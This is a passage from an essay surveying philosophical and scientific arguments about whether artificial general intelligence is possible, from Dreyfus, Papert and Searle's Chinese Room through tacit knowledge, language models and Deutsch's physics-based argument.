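In places Dreyfus went further and claimed that no digital machine can simulate human needs, because needs are indeterminate while every state of the machine is determinate. This argument is much weaker than the one about rules. Dreyfus accepts that a digital computer can simulate a continuous device if a precise mathematical function relates the device's output to its input. The feeling that our needs are indeterminate is poor evidence that no such function exists for the brain.

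### Papert's reply and a game of chess

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, answered in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He was particularly scornful of a claim that a computer-controlled mechanical arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Whether an arm can reach a ball in time is a routine engineering problem to which existential philosophy has nothing to contribute.

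His more serious complaint was that when one program failed, Dreyfus concluded that no program could succeed. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check every item in turn. With a million names, that could take a million checks. But if the list is alphabetical, a program can look at the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the right one, and repeat. About twenty checks are enough, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

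Papert also objected that Dreyfus compared computers with superhuman people. Dreyfus had pointed out that somebody betting on a horse race can never list everything that might matter. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, for example, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that leaves out such facts will sometimes bet badly, but so will any human gambler. On introspection, Papert remarked that a clear blue sky looks smooth to us although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. How thinking feels is weak evidence of how the brain does it, and even weaker evidence of how a machine must.

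In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He objected, fairly, that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. But he had also written that the boundary was near, and that significant progress would require a new kind of computer. Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary computer and used the sort of search and rules of thumb that Dreyfus thought had little future.

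So the game refuted Dreyfus's estimate of where the boundary lay in chess. It didn't show that the program noticed threats as people do, or that the same method would work for conversation. Chess later yielded to much more of the same method. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a position, so looking six moves ahead means considering

$$30^6 \approx 730\ \text{million}$$

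sequences, and each further move multiplies the total by 30. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon's forecast was thirty years out, but Dreyfus had been wrong to treat the stall as a sign that ordinary computers couldn't do it.

### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that made Dreyfus's worry about relevance more precise. Suppose a robot's program contains three facts: the table is in the kitchen, a radio is on the table, and the radio is playing. It also has a rule that when somebody moves an object to a place, the object is then in that place. The robot carries the table into the garden. The program can prove from the rule that the table is now in the garden, but it can't prove that the radio is still playing, because the rule doesn't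 exclude the possibility that moving a table stops a radio.

The programmer can add a sentence saying that it doesn't. But with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties that things can have, there may be up to

$$100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

such sentences, nearly all of them recording that nothing happens. Getting a program to know what an action leaves unchanged, without writing all this down, is the frame problem.

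Logicians have largely solved the frame problem in its original form. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to write one rule for each property: the property holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it held before and the action did not end it. The example then needs about 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. But somebody still has to list which actions end which properties. The radio will keep playing in the garden if it runs on batteries, but if it is plugged into the kitchen wall, the cable will come out. A person who has never thought about moving radios will probably see this, but the program will not account for it unless a programmer foresaw it.

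The philosopher Jerry Fodor took up this harder problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and later work. He argued that when people decide what to believe, anything they know may be relevant to anything else, and that nobody understood how a computer could find the relevant part without searching through everything. He used the example of a "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, to show that a program cannot avoid the search by assuming that an action changes very few things. When he switches on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. A program can ignore this trivial change only if it already has a way to pick out the properties worth tracking.

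Hayes objected that Fodor had turned a specific problem in logic into the whole problem of how to think sensibly. That is true, but the larger problem remains. Fodor identified an "Epistemic Cannot" in Rapaport's sense, meaning that nobody knew how a computer could judge relevance. He did not prove that no computer ever could. People also make mistakes about relevance, such as moving a table without realizing that this will pull out a cable.

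### Lead into gold

Dreyfus also compared AI research to alchemy, which gave the paper its title. Alchemists had been so successful at getting quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. At the end of the paper, he pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and begun working at the level of the atomic nucleus.

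A gold nucleus has 79 protons and a lead nucleus has 82. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change nuclei, so heating, dissolving or mixing cannot turn one metal into the other. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, turns lead into gold as a by-product of firing lead nuclei at one another at almost the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss, their intense electromagnetic fields can knock three protons out of one of them, leaving a gold nucleus.

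In 2025 the team that runs ALICE, one of the collider's experiments, published measurements of this process. The collisions there produce up to about 89,000 gold nuclei per second. From 2015 to 2018, the four main experiments together made about 86 billion, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. Each nucleus lasts a tiny fraction of a second before it hits part of the machine and breaks up. Even if somebody could collect them all, a gold ring of 5 grams contains about 1.5 × 10²² atoms, and making that many would take

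$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{22}}{89{,}000\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than five billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

Nuclear reactions can therefore turn lead into gold, though not practically, while chemical reactions cannot. If AI research in 1965 was like alchemy, it was using the wrong process to reach a possible goal. (The physicist David Deutsch later mocked a different method by comparing it to building skyscrapers so tall that they fly.) Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy doesn't show that some other process could produce intelligence, since perpetual motion also attracted centuries of failed attempts and turned out to be impossible by any method. At most, the comparison shows a limit on one way of working.

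### Cyc and Denning's tacit knowledge

AI researchers responded to the early failures by giving their programs more knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes how the central question changed from how to find a few powerful techniques to how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it. Marvin Minsky, who led much of this work at MIT, thought great intelligence would need about a million facts.

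In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives examples too obvious to appear in a textbook. People have to be awake to eat. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't make two tables. After forty years Cyc contained 25 million entries, an average of about 1,700 added each day.

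The computer scientist Peter Denning considers Cyc evidence that the whole approach is hopeless. Denning (2027) argues in *Turing's Mistake* that AI has ignored tacit knowledge, what people know but cannot put into words. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists his five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skills of performance, and social and historical culture. For instance, a virtuoso violinist can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how.

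Denning calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can only work on what somebody or something has encoded in a physical form it can process. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, and human intelligence depends on it, so he concludes that no computer will have human intelligence. He had made much the same case in a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, *Can Machines Be in Language?*, which also argues that language models can't infer tacit knowledge from text, because people never wrote it down.

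It isn't clear whether he thinks AGI is impossible in principle or only a long way off. The publisher's description of *Turing's Mistake* says that machines can never know tacit knowledge, but also that people who seek AGI "have a long wait ahead".

Cyc's failure partly supports Denning. It contained 25 times as many facts as Minsky had asked for and still didn't give expert systems the common sense of an expert, so another few million seem unlikely to have been enough. But one failed project can't show whether the missing knowledge was impossible to state, people had stated too little of it, or the program made poor use of what it had. Some researchers still want such a resource. Gordon, Grosof and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have gaps in their knowledge and that robots lack the world knowledge they need for planning, and they call the absence of a general, checkable source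 of such knowledge a critical deficiency.

### Skill from examples

Denning's argument depends on treating "nobody can put it into words" as if it meant "nothing can encode it". A recording of the violinist encodes the sound, and sensors can record the position and pressure of the fingers and bow, without the violinist having to explain anything. A computer then needs a way to acquire the skill from such records.

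Machine learning is a way of doing this. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* contrasts older systems, whose rules human experts wrote by hand, with systems that form their own models by finding patterns in data. In a very simple case, a person operates a ball-throwing machine and sets its dial by feel. For a target 2 metres away, she turns the dial to 6. A program tries to copy her by multiplying the distance by an adjustable number *w*, which starts at 1. It would choose 2, so its error is 4. The program corrects *w* by adding a tenth of the error times the distance:

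$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 + 0.1 \times 4 \times 2 = 1.8.$$

Its next choice is 3.6, then 4.56, and with more repetitions its choices approach 6 as *w* approaches 3. The operator never stated a rule and may not know one. A neural network does the same kind of thing with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it can copy far more complicated skills.

Denning accepts the general principle. In *In Large Language Models We Trust?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he explains that a large enough network with enough training data can approximate any continuous and bounded function as closely as anyone likes, from observed inputs and outputs alone. He adds, correctly, that this guarantee doesn't cover language, where a small change in the input can require a completely different output. It also leaves open how much data is enough, which later critics of AGI have made a separate argument. But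 unlike language, many physical skills are fairly continuous, so it is odd to single them out as something no machine can acquire. The announcement of his book also reports his view that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which people cannot read, and this would mean that a digital computer can hold tacit knowledge.

Chess, Dreyfus's own example, shows how much difference learning makes. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves for the program to explore. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish did. That is still far more counting out than any human does, but the network also does something close to zeroing in.

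When Dreyfus returned to neural networks in the early 1990s, he also replied that examples alone don't determine how to treat a new case, because any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others. To generalise as we do, a network would have to share our sense of what counts as similar, and he thought that might require our needs and a body like ours. This is a reasonable worry, and researchers can test it by giving machines new cases.

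One such test uses pairs of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". The reader has to say what "it" refers to, which takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 as a measure of common sense, and by 2019 language models were getting more than 90% of a standard set right. Harder tests followed, including SimpleBench, which uses trick questions about everyday situations, such as how many whole ice cubes will be left after several minutes in a hot frying pan. The best model scored about 42% in early 2025 and 76% that November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A small group of people had averaged 84%. So models with no bodies had acquired a good deal of common sense, though it was still less reliable than people's.

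Results with robots bear more directly on the body. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of robots doing housework in roughly a hundred places, along with data from other robots and from the web. The company then tested robots running the model on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The more homes the training had included, the better the robots did in new ones, and with about a hundred they did nearly as well as a robot that had trained in the test home. A later model also learned from its own practice and from human corrections, and made espresso for thirteen hours. These robots were slower and clumsier than people and had arms on wheels instead of humanlike bodies, but they could pick up skills that nobody had written down and use them in unfamiliar rooms.

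Denning adds that a robot could not grasp how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it concerns experience rather than capability. He also says that language models will never produce thought indistinguishable from human thought, which he describes as the aim of the Turing test. But some models have already passed that test, at least in short conversations.

Expert judgement is a harder case. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. They relied mostly on tacit knowledge built up by talking to one another in a closed group. A model trained only on published papers has no access to those conversations, which is a good reason to doubt its judgement of fringe science. But a human student who had only read the papers would have the same problem, and would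 solve it by joining the group. The argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't take part in the conversations too, or learn from recordings of them.

### Whether learning answers Dreyfus

The success of machine learning confirms much of what Dreyfus said about hand-written rules. Researchers made real progress on translation, conversation and recognising distorted patterns when they stopped trying to state the rules and trained networks on examples. But he was wrong that digital computers could not do these things, because the networks that now do them run on digital computers. In 2026 such systems also proved important theorems, a kind of task he had classed with chess.

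The success of neural networks also shows that the impossibility Dreyfus found was a practical one. A trained network is a long list of numbers and some exact instructions for multiplying and adding them, so a set of formal rules for translating Russian does exist. People couldn't discover those rules by reflecting on how they translate, and they couldn't feasibly copy them out by hand either. At Turing's pace of a thousand binary digits a day, one programmer would need nearly eighteen million years to type in the numbers that make up LLaMA-3.1-405B. Writing intelligence by hand is clearly impossible in practice, but the finished program runs on the same kind of machine that Dreyfus thought would never manage it.

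## From 1980: the Chinese Room and the difference between simulating and having a mind

Dreyfus predicted that computers would fail at things people do easily, but John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that they would succeed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the computer answers questions as well as a person does.

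He called his target "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

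### The room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching some shapes with others and for handing certain shapes back. He doesn't know that they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the rules a program. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

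He also answers questions in English about English stories. The two sets of answers seem equally good to the people outside, but he understands the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about hamburgers. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

In later work he put the argument in steps:

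1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, or syntax.
2. Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Syntax is not enough to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the room is meant to support step 3. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered with a parallel case. Someone in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. This produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. An observer in the 1860s might have wrongly concluded that electromagnetism is not enough to produce light. The room looks dark because a magnet waved three times a second produces waves whose frequency is more than a hundred trillion times too low for anyone to see.

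Searle replied that waves have physical effects while formal symbols have none of their own. That is true of the symbols in a printed program, but a running program is a physical process. Step 3 may still be right, but it is a generalisation from one imagined case, and people's intuitions about such cases can be wrong.

### Systems, robots and water pipes

Some of Searle's colleagues at Berkeley objected that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. He argued that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

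But this doesn't show that nothing understands. Suppose the rules produce the answers of a woman from Chengdu who loves dumplings. If someone asks the man in English what he likes to eat, he says lasagne. If someone asks him in Chinese, he writes the characters for dumplings without knowing that he has mentioned food. The Chinese answers express consistent tastes and memories that aren't his. So his sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese can't settle whether something else does. Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems and replied that the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another, which his opponents deny. He also objected that if processing information were enough, his stomach would understand too, but unlike the Chinese subsystem, a stomach can't answer questions.

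The size of the task makes intuition even less reliable. To produce one word or part of a word, LLaMA-3.1-405B needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 405 billion numbers. A man who did one operation per second without sleeping would need

$$\frac{2 \times 405 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 26{,}000\ \text{years}.$$

Nobody has a reliable intuition about what such a process would understand. But Searle was right that his opponents can't prove their case by pointing to the system's good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough for understanding. Neither side has shown whether the system understands.

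Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal connections with things in the world. In response, Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. He added that anyone who proposes the robot has conceded that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. This is a good point against strong AI as he defined it, but not against the engineering view, since engineers can give an AGI cameras.

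Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined replacing the cells with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding. This answer is weaker than the other two, because a single nerve cell doesn't understand Chinese either, and Searle never identified the power that cells have and pipes lack.

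### What Searle allowed

Searle thought that some machines can think, although he is easily misread as denying it. He counted people among them, writing of our bodies and brains, "We are precisely such machines." He also thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that quite different chemistry might work too, so Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. Bishop and Nasuto, who are sympathetic to Searle, also stress in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) that he never denied that machines could be conscious.

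The Chinese Room also sets no limit on what a machine can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He wrote that a system could have human capacities in some area without any understanding, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. An AGI would be a larger room that could answer questions about medicine and law, and learn the language Karakalpak. Searle would say that it understood none of this, but a patient could still benefit from its diagnosis.

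Some critics suspect that the behaviour of a machine without understanding or consciousness will eventually reveal what it lacks. That may be true of some tasks, but it needs evidence that the Chinese Room can't provide. Even people can apparently do some things without conscious experience. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as DB, who had lost part of his visual cortex and said he saw nothing in much of his left field of view. When they asked him to guess, he could tell horizontal from vertical lines there far more often than chance would predict. Patients like DB rarely use such information unprompted, so conscious experience may well help people to see, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs it to do the same task.

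### When a simulation is the real thing

In his best-known comparison, Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Whether simulating a process amounts to carrying it out depends on the process. A storm has to drop water, and digestion has to break down food, so a simulation of either isn't the real thing. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator and displays 91 for 34 + 57 has really added the numbers, and a shopkeeper can charge a customer that amount. Deep Blue also won a real chess match when it beat Kasparov.

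| Activity | What counts as doing it | Does a simulation do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raining | Water falls | No |
| Digesting | Food breaks down into nutrients | No |
| Adding | The answer is the sum | Yes |
| Playing chess | The moves are legal and respond to the opponent's | Yes |
| Proving a theorem | Every step follows from earlier ones | Yes |
| Being in pain | It hurts | Disputed |

The word "reasoning" covers two of these cases. Suppose a program works out from a family's messages that the car key must be in the blue coat. If reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the evidence supports, the program has reasoned, and the family will find the key. If reasoning also requires understanding what a key is, in Searle's sense, then whether the program has reasoned is as disputed as whether the room understands Chinese. AGI requires only reasoning in the first sense.

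Programs can also produce physical results when connected to suitable devices. A simulated pancreas secretes nothing, but the program in an artificial pancreas estimates from glucose sensor readings how much insulin a diabetic needs, and a pump delivers it.

### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a similar thought experiment about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But then the islander asks for advice on a catapult she has built for coconuts, and later writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks. The octopus can't help because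 it doesn't know what these words refer to.

Unlike Searle's room, Bender and Koller's octopus fails, because complicated enough questions would necessarily reveal how shallow its understanding is, as Guerzhoy presents the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). In his later taxonomy of arguments against language models, Guerzhoy finds two claims in Bender and Koller's paper. The first is testable: a model can't learn to write accurately about the world from text alone. The second is that training on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", which he classes as a category-error argument.

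The evidence counts against the testable claim. Bender and Koller found that OpenAI's GPT-2 couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no "pure LM", meaning a model trained only on text, could do so. In the same year OpenAI's GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, correctly answered every two-digit addition in a test after seeing a few examples, and about 80% of three-digit ones. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears too, but that is weaker evidence because they were trained on a great deal of such advice, and many were also trained on pictures, whereas the octopus has only two people's messages.

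Text also contains more information about the world than the story suggests. Someone with a table of the distances between fifty unnamed cities could use an atlas to work out which city is which, because only one assignment of names fits all the distances. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map these embeddings onto the ones that vision models produce for images, and so find the right visual concept from text alone. The octopus has no atlas, so it couldn't point to a coconut. But it may already know how coconuts relate to ropes, trees and food, and might need to see only a few objects to work out the rest.

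Whether it would then know what the words mean depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, but points out that other mainstream definitions don't support it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) distinguishes knowing how a language is structured, for which text is enough, from acting in the world, which also takes motor skills. Bender and Koller's argument applies to one kind of training rather than to machines in general, because they left open whether a model could learn meaning from pictures, or from computer code along with its expected output.

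### The "Abstraction Fallacy"

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no computer program can produce conscious experience. He works at Google DeepMind, but according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine's physical states, such as voltages, vary continuously and are not symbols in themselves.
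2. The machine computes only if somebody groups those states into a finite set of symbols and decides what they stand for. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.
3. The mapmaker needs concepts to do this, and concepts come from experience. For example, the concept of red comes from seeing red things.
4. So computation depends on experience and can't be what produces it.

For example, suppose an electronic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers let "high" stand for 1, the gate computes AND, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they let "high" stand for 0, the same gate computes OR, giving 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate determines which of these it computes. Lerchner's own example is a sequence of voltages that could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a series of stock prices.

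Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that such labels depend on an observer but argue that some features of a computation don't. Whatever anyone calls the voltages, lowering one input of the gate when both are high will make the output drop. How the output would respond to different inputs is a property of the device, and anybody can test it by changing the inputs. Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on this kind of causal organisation. They don't claim that such organisation is enough for consciousness, or that any existing machine is conscious.

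Bishop and Nasuto reply, on Lerchner's side, that somebody still has to choose the system's boundaries and which of its states count. But describing anything requires such choices. Geographers have to decide where a river ends and the sea begins, but the water flows whether or not they decide.

Lerchner also has to explain why brains don't need a mapmaker of their own. He answers that a living organism divides up its surroundings through its own metabolism, and that its experience comes from its physical make-up. That may be so, but then the difference between brains and computers depends on a claim about metabolism that his analysis of computation doesn't establish. He also argues that if running an algorithm gave a robot experience, the material of its chip would alone have to make the chip capable of consciousness, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because different programs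 cause different patterns of current in the same chip.

Lerchner concedes more about robots than Searle did. He agrees that cameras and limbs can connect a robot's symbols to the things they refer to, and denies only that this would give the robot experience. He also expects engineers to develop highly capable AGI, which he describes as a "non-sentient tool". If his argument succeeds, it rules out conscious programs but not AGI.

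### The paper test

The statistician William M. Briggs does conclude that AGI is impossible. In *The Paper Test Shows Why AGI Is Not Possible*, Briggs (2026) asks the reader to write down every 1 and 0 in a computer at one tick of its clock, then do the same on a new sheet for the next tick, and so on. Flipping through the sheets gives the same sequence as in the computer. The flipping paper is obviously not alive, conscious or intelligent. Briggs argues that the computer differs only in using electricity, so it isn't intelligent either, and no computer will ever be an AGI.

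A flip-book, though, only records what the computer did. If someone asks it a new question, the next page is the same as before. In the computer, each state causes the next, and a different question leads to different states. Ma and Kanai draw this distinction between a single sequence of events and a device's causal organisation. Briggs could remove the difference by having somebody work out every new page from the program's rules, but the paper would then answer new questions as well as the computer does, just like Searle's room.

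Briggs considers the objection that one could also write down the state of a brain. He answers that brains change continuously and have no clock, so nobody could write down their exact states. Turing had already replied that a machine can give plausible human answers without reproducing a continuous system exactly. Even if computers can't be conscious, the paper test gives no reason to think that an AGI would have to be conscious.

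### The wrong material

These arguments are the best support for the claim that a computer, like a table, is made of the wrong material. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle calls such things "the wrong kind of stuff" to understand anything, whatever program they run. He may be right about understanding and consciousness. But he and Lerchner both allow that people might build a conscious machine from something other than living tissue, so even for consciousness they haven't shown that artificial minds are impossible in principle.

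Material affects capability mainly through speed, energy use and reliability. A computer made of stones and toilet paper could in principle run a language model, but it would be far too slow to hold a conversation. Searle's man would take 26,000 years to produce a word that silicon chips produce in a fraction of a second. Someone who thinks silicon is the wrong material for AGI would have to name an intellectual task that silicon can't do, or can't do fast enough, and explain why another material could, but Searle, Lerchner and Briggs don't name such a task.

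## From 1985: the argument from physics that artificial general intelligence is possible

In 1950 Turing had answers for people who said that machines couldn't think, but admitted that he had no very convincing argument that they could. In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch published a principle that supplies the main premise of such an argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is a physical system of finite size, and it works by physical processes alone.
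2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any such system as closely as anyone wants.
3. So a computer could respond to incoming signals as a brain would.
4. A brain with suitable senses and muscles can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that humans can.
5. So a computer with suitable sensors and limbs could do the same, and AGI is possible in principle.

By the same reasoning, a computer could simulate a watermelon, but the simulation would not be edible. The argument works for AGI because a simulation that gives the right answers to an intellectual task has done the task, as with adding or playing chess.

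### Deutsch's principle

The Church–Turing thesis can't establish step 2, because it covers what people can calculate by following a fixed procedure, and nobody knows whether a brain at work is following one. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) made a much stronger claim, which others later named the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle: a single universal machine, operating "by finite means", can perfectly simulate any physical system on which people could experiment. "Finite means" implies that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, according to a rule that can be stated in full. A perfect simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, or the same probabilities where chance is involved.

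The thesis could be true even if the principle were false. Suppose a physicist found a crystal that glowed whenever someone fed it a program that would run forever. People following fixed procedures would still be unable to solve the halting problem, as the thesis implies, but no Turing machine could simulate the crystal. Deutsch saw nothing contradictory in such a device. Experimenters could test it by running the programs on an ordinary computer and checking whether any that had made the crystal glow eventually stopped. In his view, what machines can compute depends on physics, not logic, and even pocket calculators work only because the laws of nature happen to allow devices that add.

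If the world obeyed classical physics, Turing's own machine would break the principle. A pendulum can start at any of a continuous range of angles, and a finite string of symbols can't pick out every one of them exactly. Quantum physics fits the principle better. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite number of distinguishable states. Work on black holes suggested to him that everything inside a surface of area *A* has at most

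$$N = \exp\left(\frac{A c^3}{4 \hbar G}\right)$$

such states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the constant of gravity and ħ a constant of quantum physics. For a sphere 20 cm across, big enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 1.2 × 10⁶⁸. This is an absurdly large number of states, but it is finite.

A quantum computer can calculate only the functions that a Turing machine can, though it can be far faster. To describe 300 particles with two states each, an ordinary computer may have to store about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers (2³⁰⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could describe them with 300 two-state parts. Simulating a brain particle by particle would therefore require a quantum computer, unless the quantum details turn out not to matter.

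### Objections to the argument

Descartes would have rejected step 1, because he thought reason belonged to a soul that isn't made of matter. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes what the brain does in a way that no machine could imitate. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. If Descartes was right, AGI could be impossible in principle, but some nerve cells would also have to fire when physics and chemistry imply that they shouldn't. No experiment has found any that do.

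Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is mathematically impossible, but in *Why machines will still not rule the world* they describe themselves as strict materialists. They dispute three other parts of the argument.

Critics correctly object that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Deutsch made much the same point in 1985, writing that whether nature satisfies the principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He gave the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy, which nobody has proved either, and which physicists trust because their well-tested theories all obey it. In 2012 he wrote, less cautiously, that he had proved the universality of computation in the 1980s, but he had shown only that quantum theory is compatible with it.

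If the principle failed for brains, step 2 would fail too, so this objection does concern possibility. But the argument only needs the principle to hold for brains. Some exotic system might violate it without making any difference to a brain, which is warm, wet tissue at ordinary pressure, and the known laws for atoms in those conditions are computable. Penrose, who submitted Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society for him, believes that brains use uncomputable physics, but his view depends on a theory that nobody has found. Landgrebe and Smith add that modern physics models nature very incompletely, and mostly in artificial or idealised settings. That is a fair point about what physicists can predict, but much weaker evidence about whether the laws are computable, since people can know an equation exactly and still be unable to solve it for anything as messy as a brain.

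Landgrebe and Smith's second objection is that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody can obtain these for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. This objection is about feasibility, since they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both. They thereby concede a lot, because a program for human intelligence may exist even if nobody can find it by measuring a brain.

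One argument that AGI is impossible rests on a law of physics. Nobody can measure the complete quantum state of a single object, so nobody can make an exact copy of a particular person's brain. But an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. People remain intelligent when they drink coffee, have a mild fever or lose some nerve cells, even though each of these disturbs an enormous number of particles. So most of the physical details of a brain can't matter for intelligence, though nobody knows exactly which ones do.

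Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not be a model that could predict an open, changing environment. But people don't have such a model either. They guess, get things wrong and adjust. And unlike Briggs's flip-book, a simulation that follows the same laws as the brain would respond to what happens to it. The objection counts against the possibility of AGI only if intelligence requires predictions of that kind, and that claim is part of Landgrebe and Smith's wider argument that mathematics can't model human intelligence.

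Another way to attack step 2 would be to show that some part of thinking is uncomputable. According to Rapaport, this would take a mathematical or logical proof, because computability is a mathematical notion. The critic needs something like the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable, and sixty years of failed programs would not be enough. Many people have tried to find such a proof for thinking, but none of their arguments has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI shouldn't succeed.

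Rapaport also notes that "thinking" is an informal notion, so nobody can prove a theorem about it without first replacing it with an exact definition. The lack of a proof that thinking is uncomputable is therefore weaker evidence for computability than it looks, since the proof might be missing even if thinking were uncomputable. Nobody can prove that thinking is computable either. Rapaport compares that claim to the Church–Turing thesis, which people support with examples, and thinks researchers should test it one ability at a time.

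### What it would take to emulate a brain

Chalmers uses "emulation" for a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His emulation argument goes beyond possibility and makes a forecast:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
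4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

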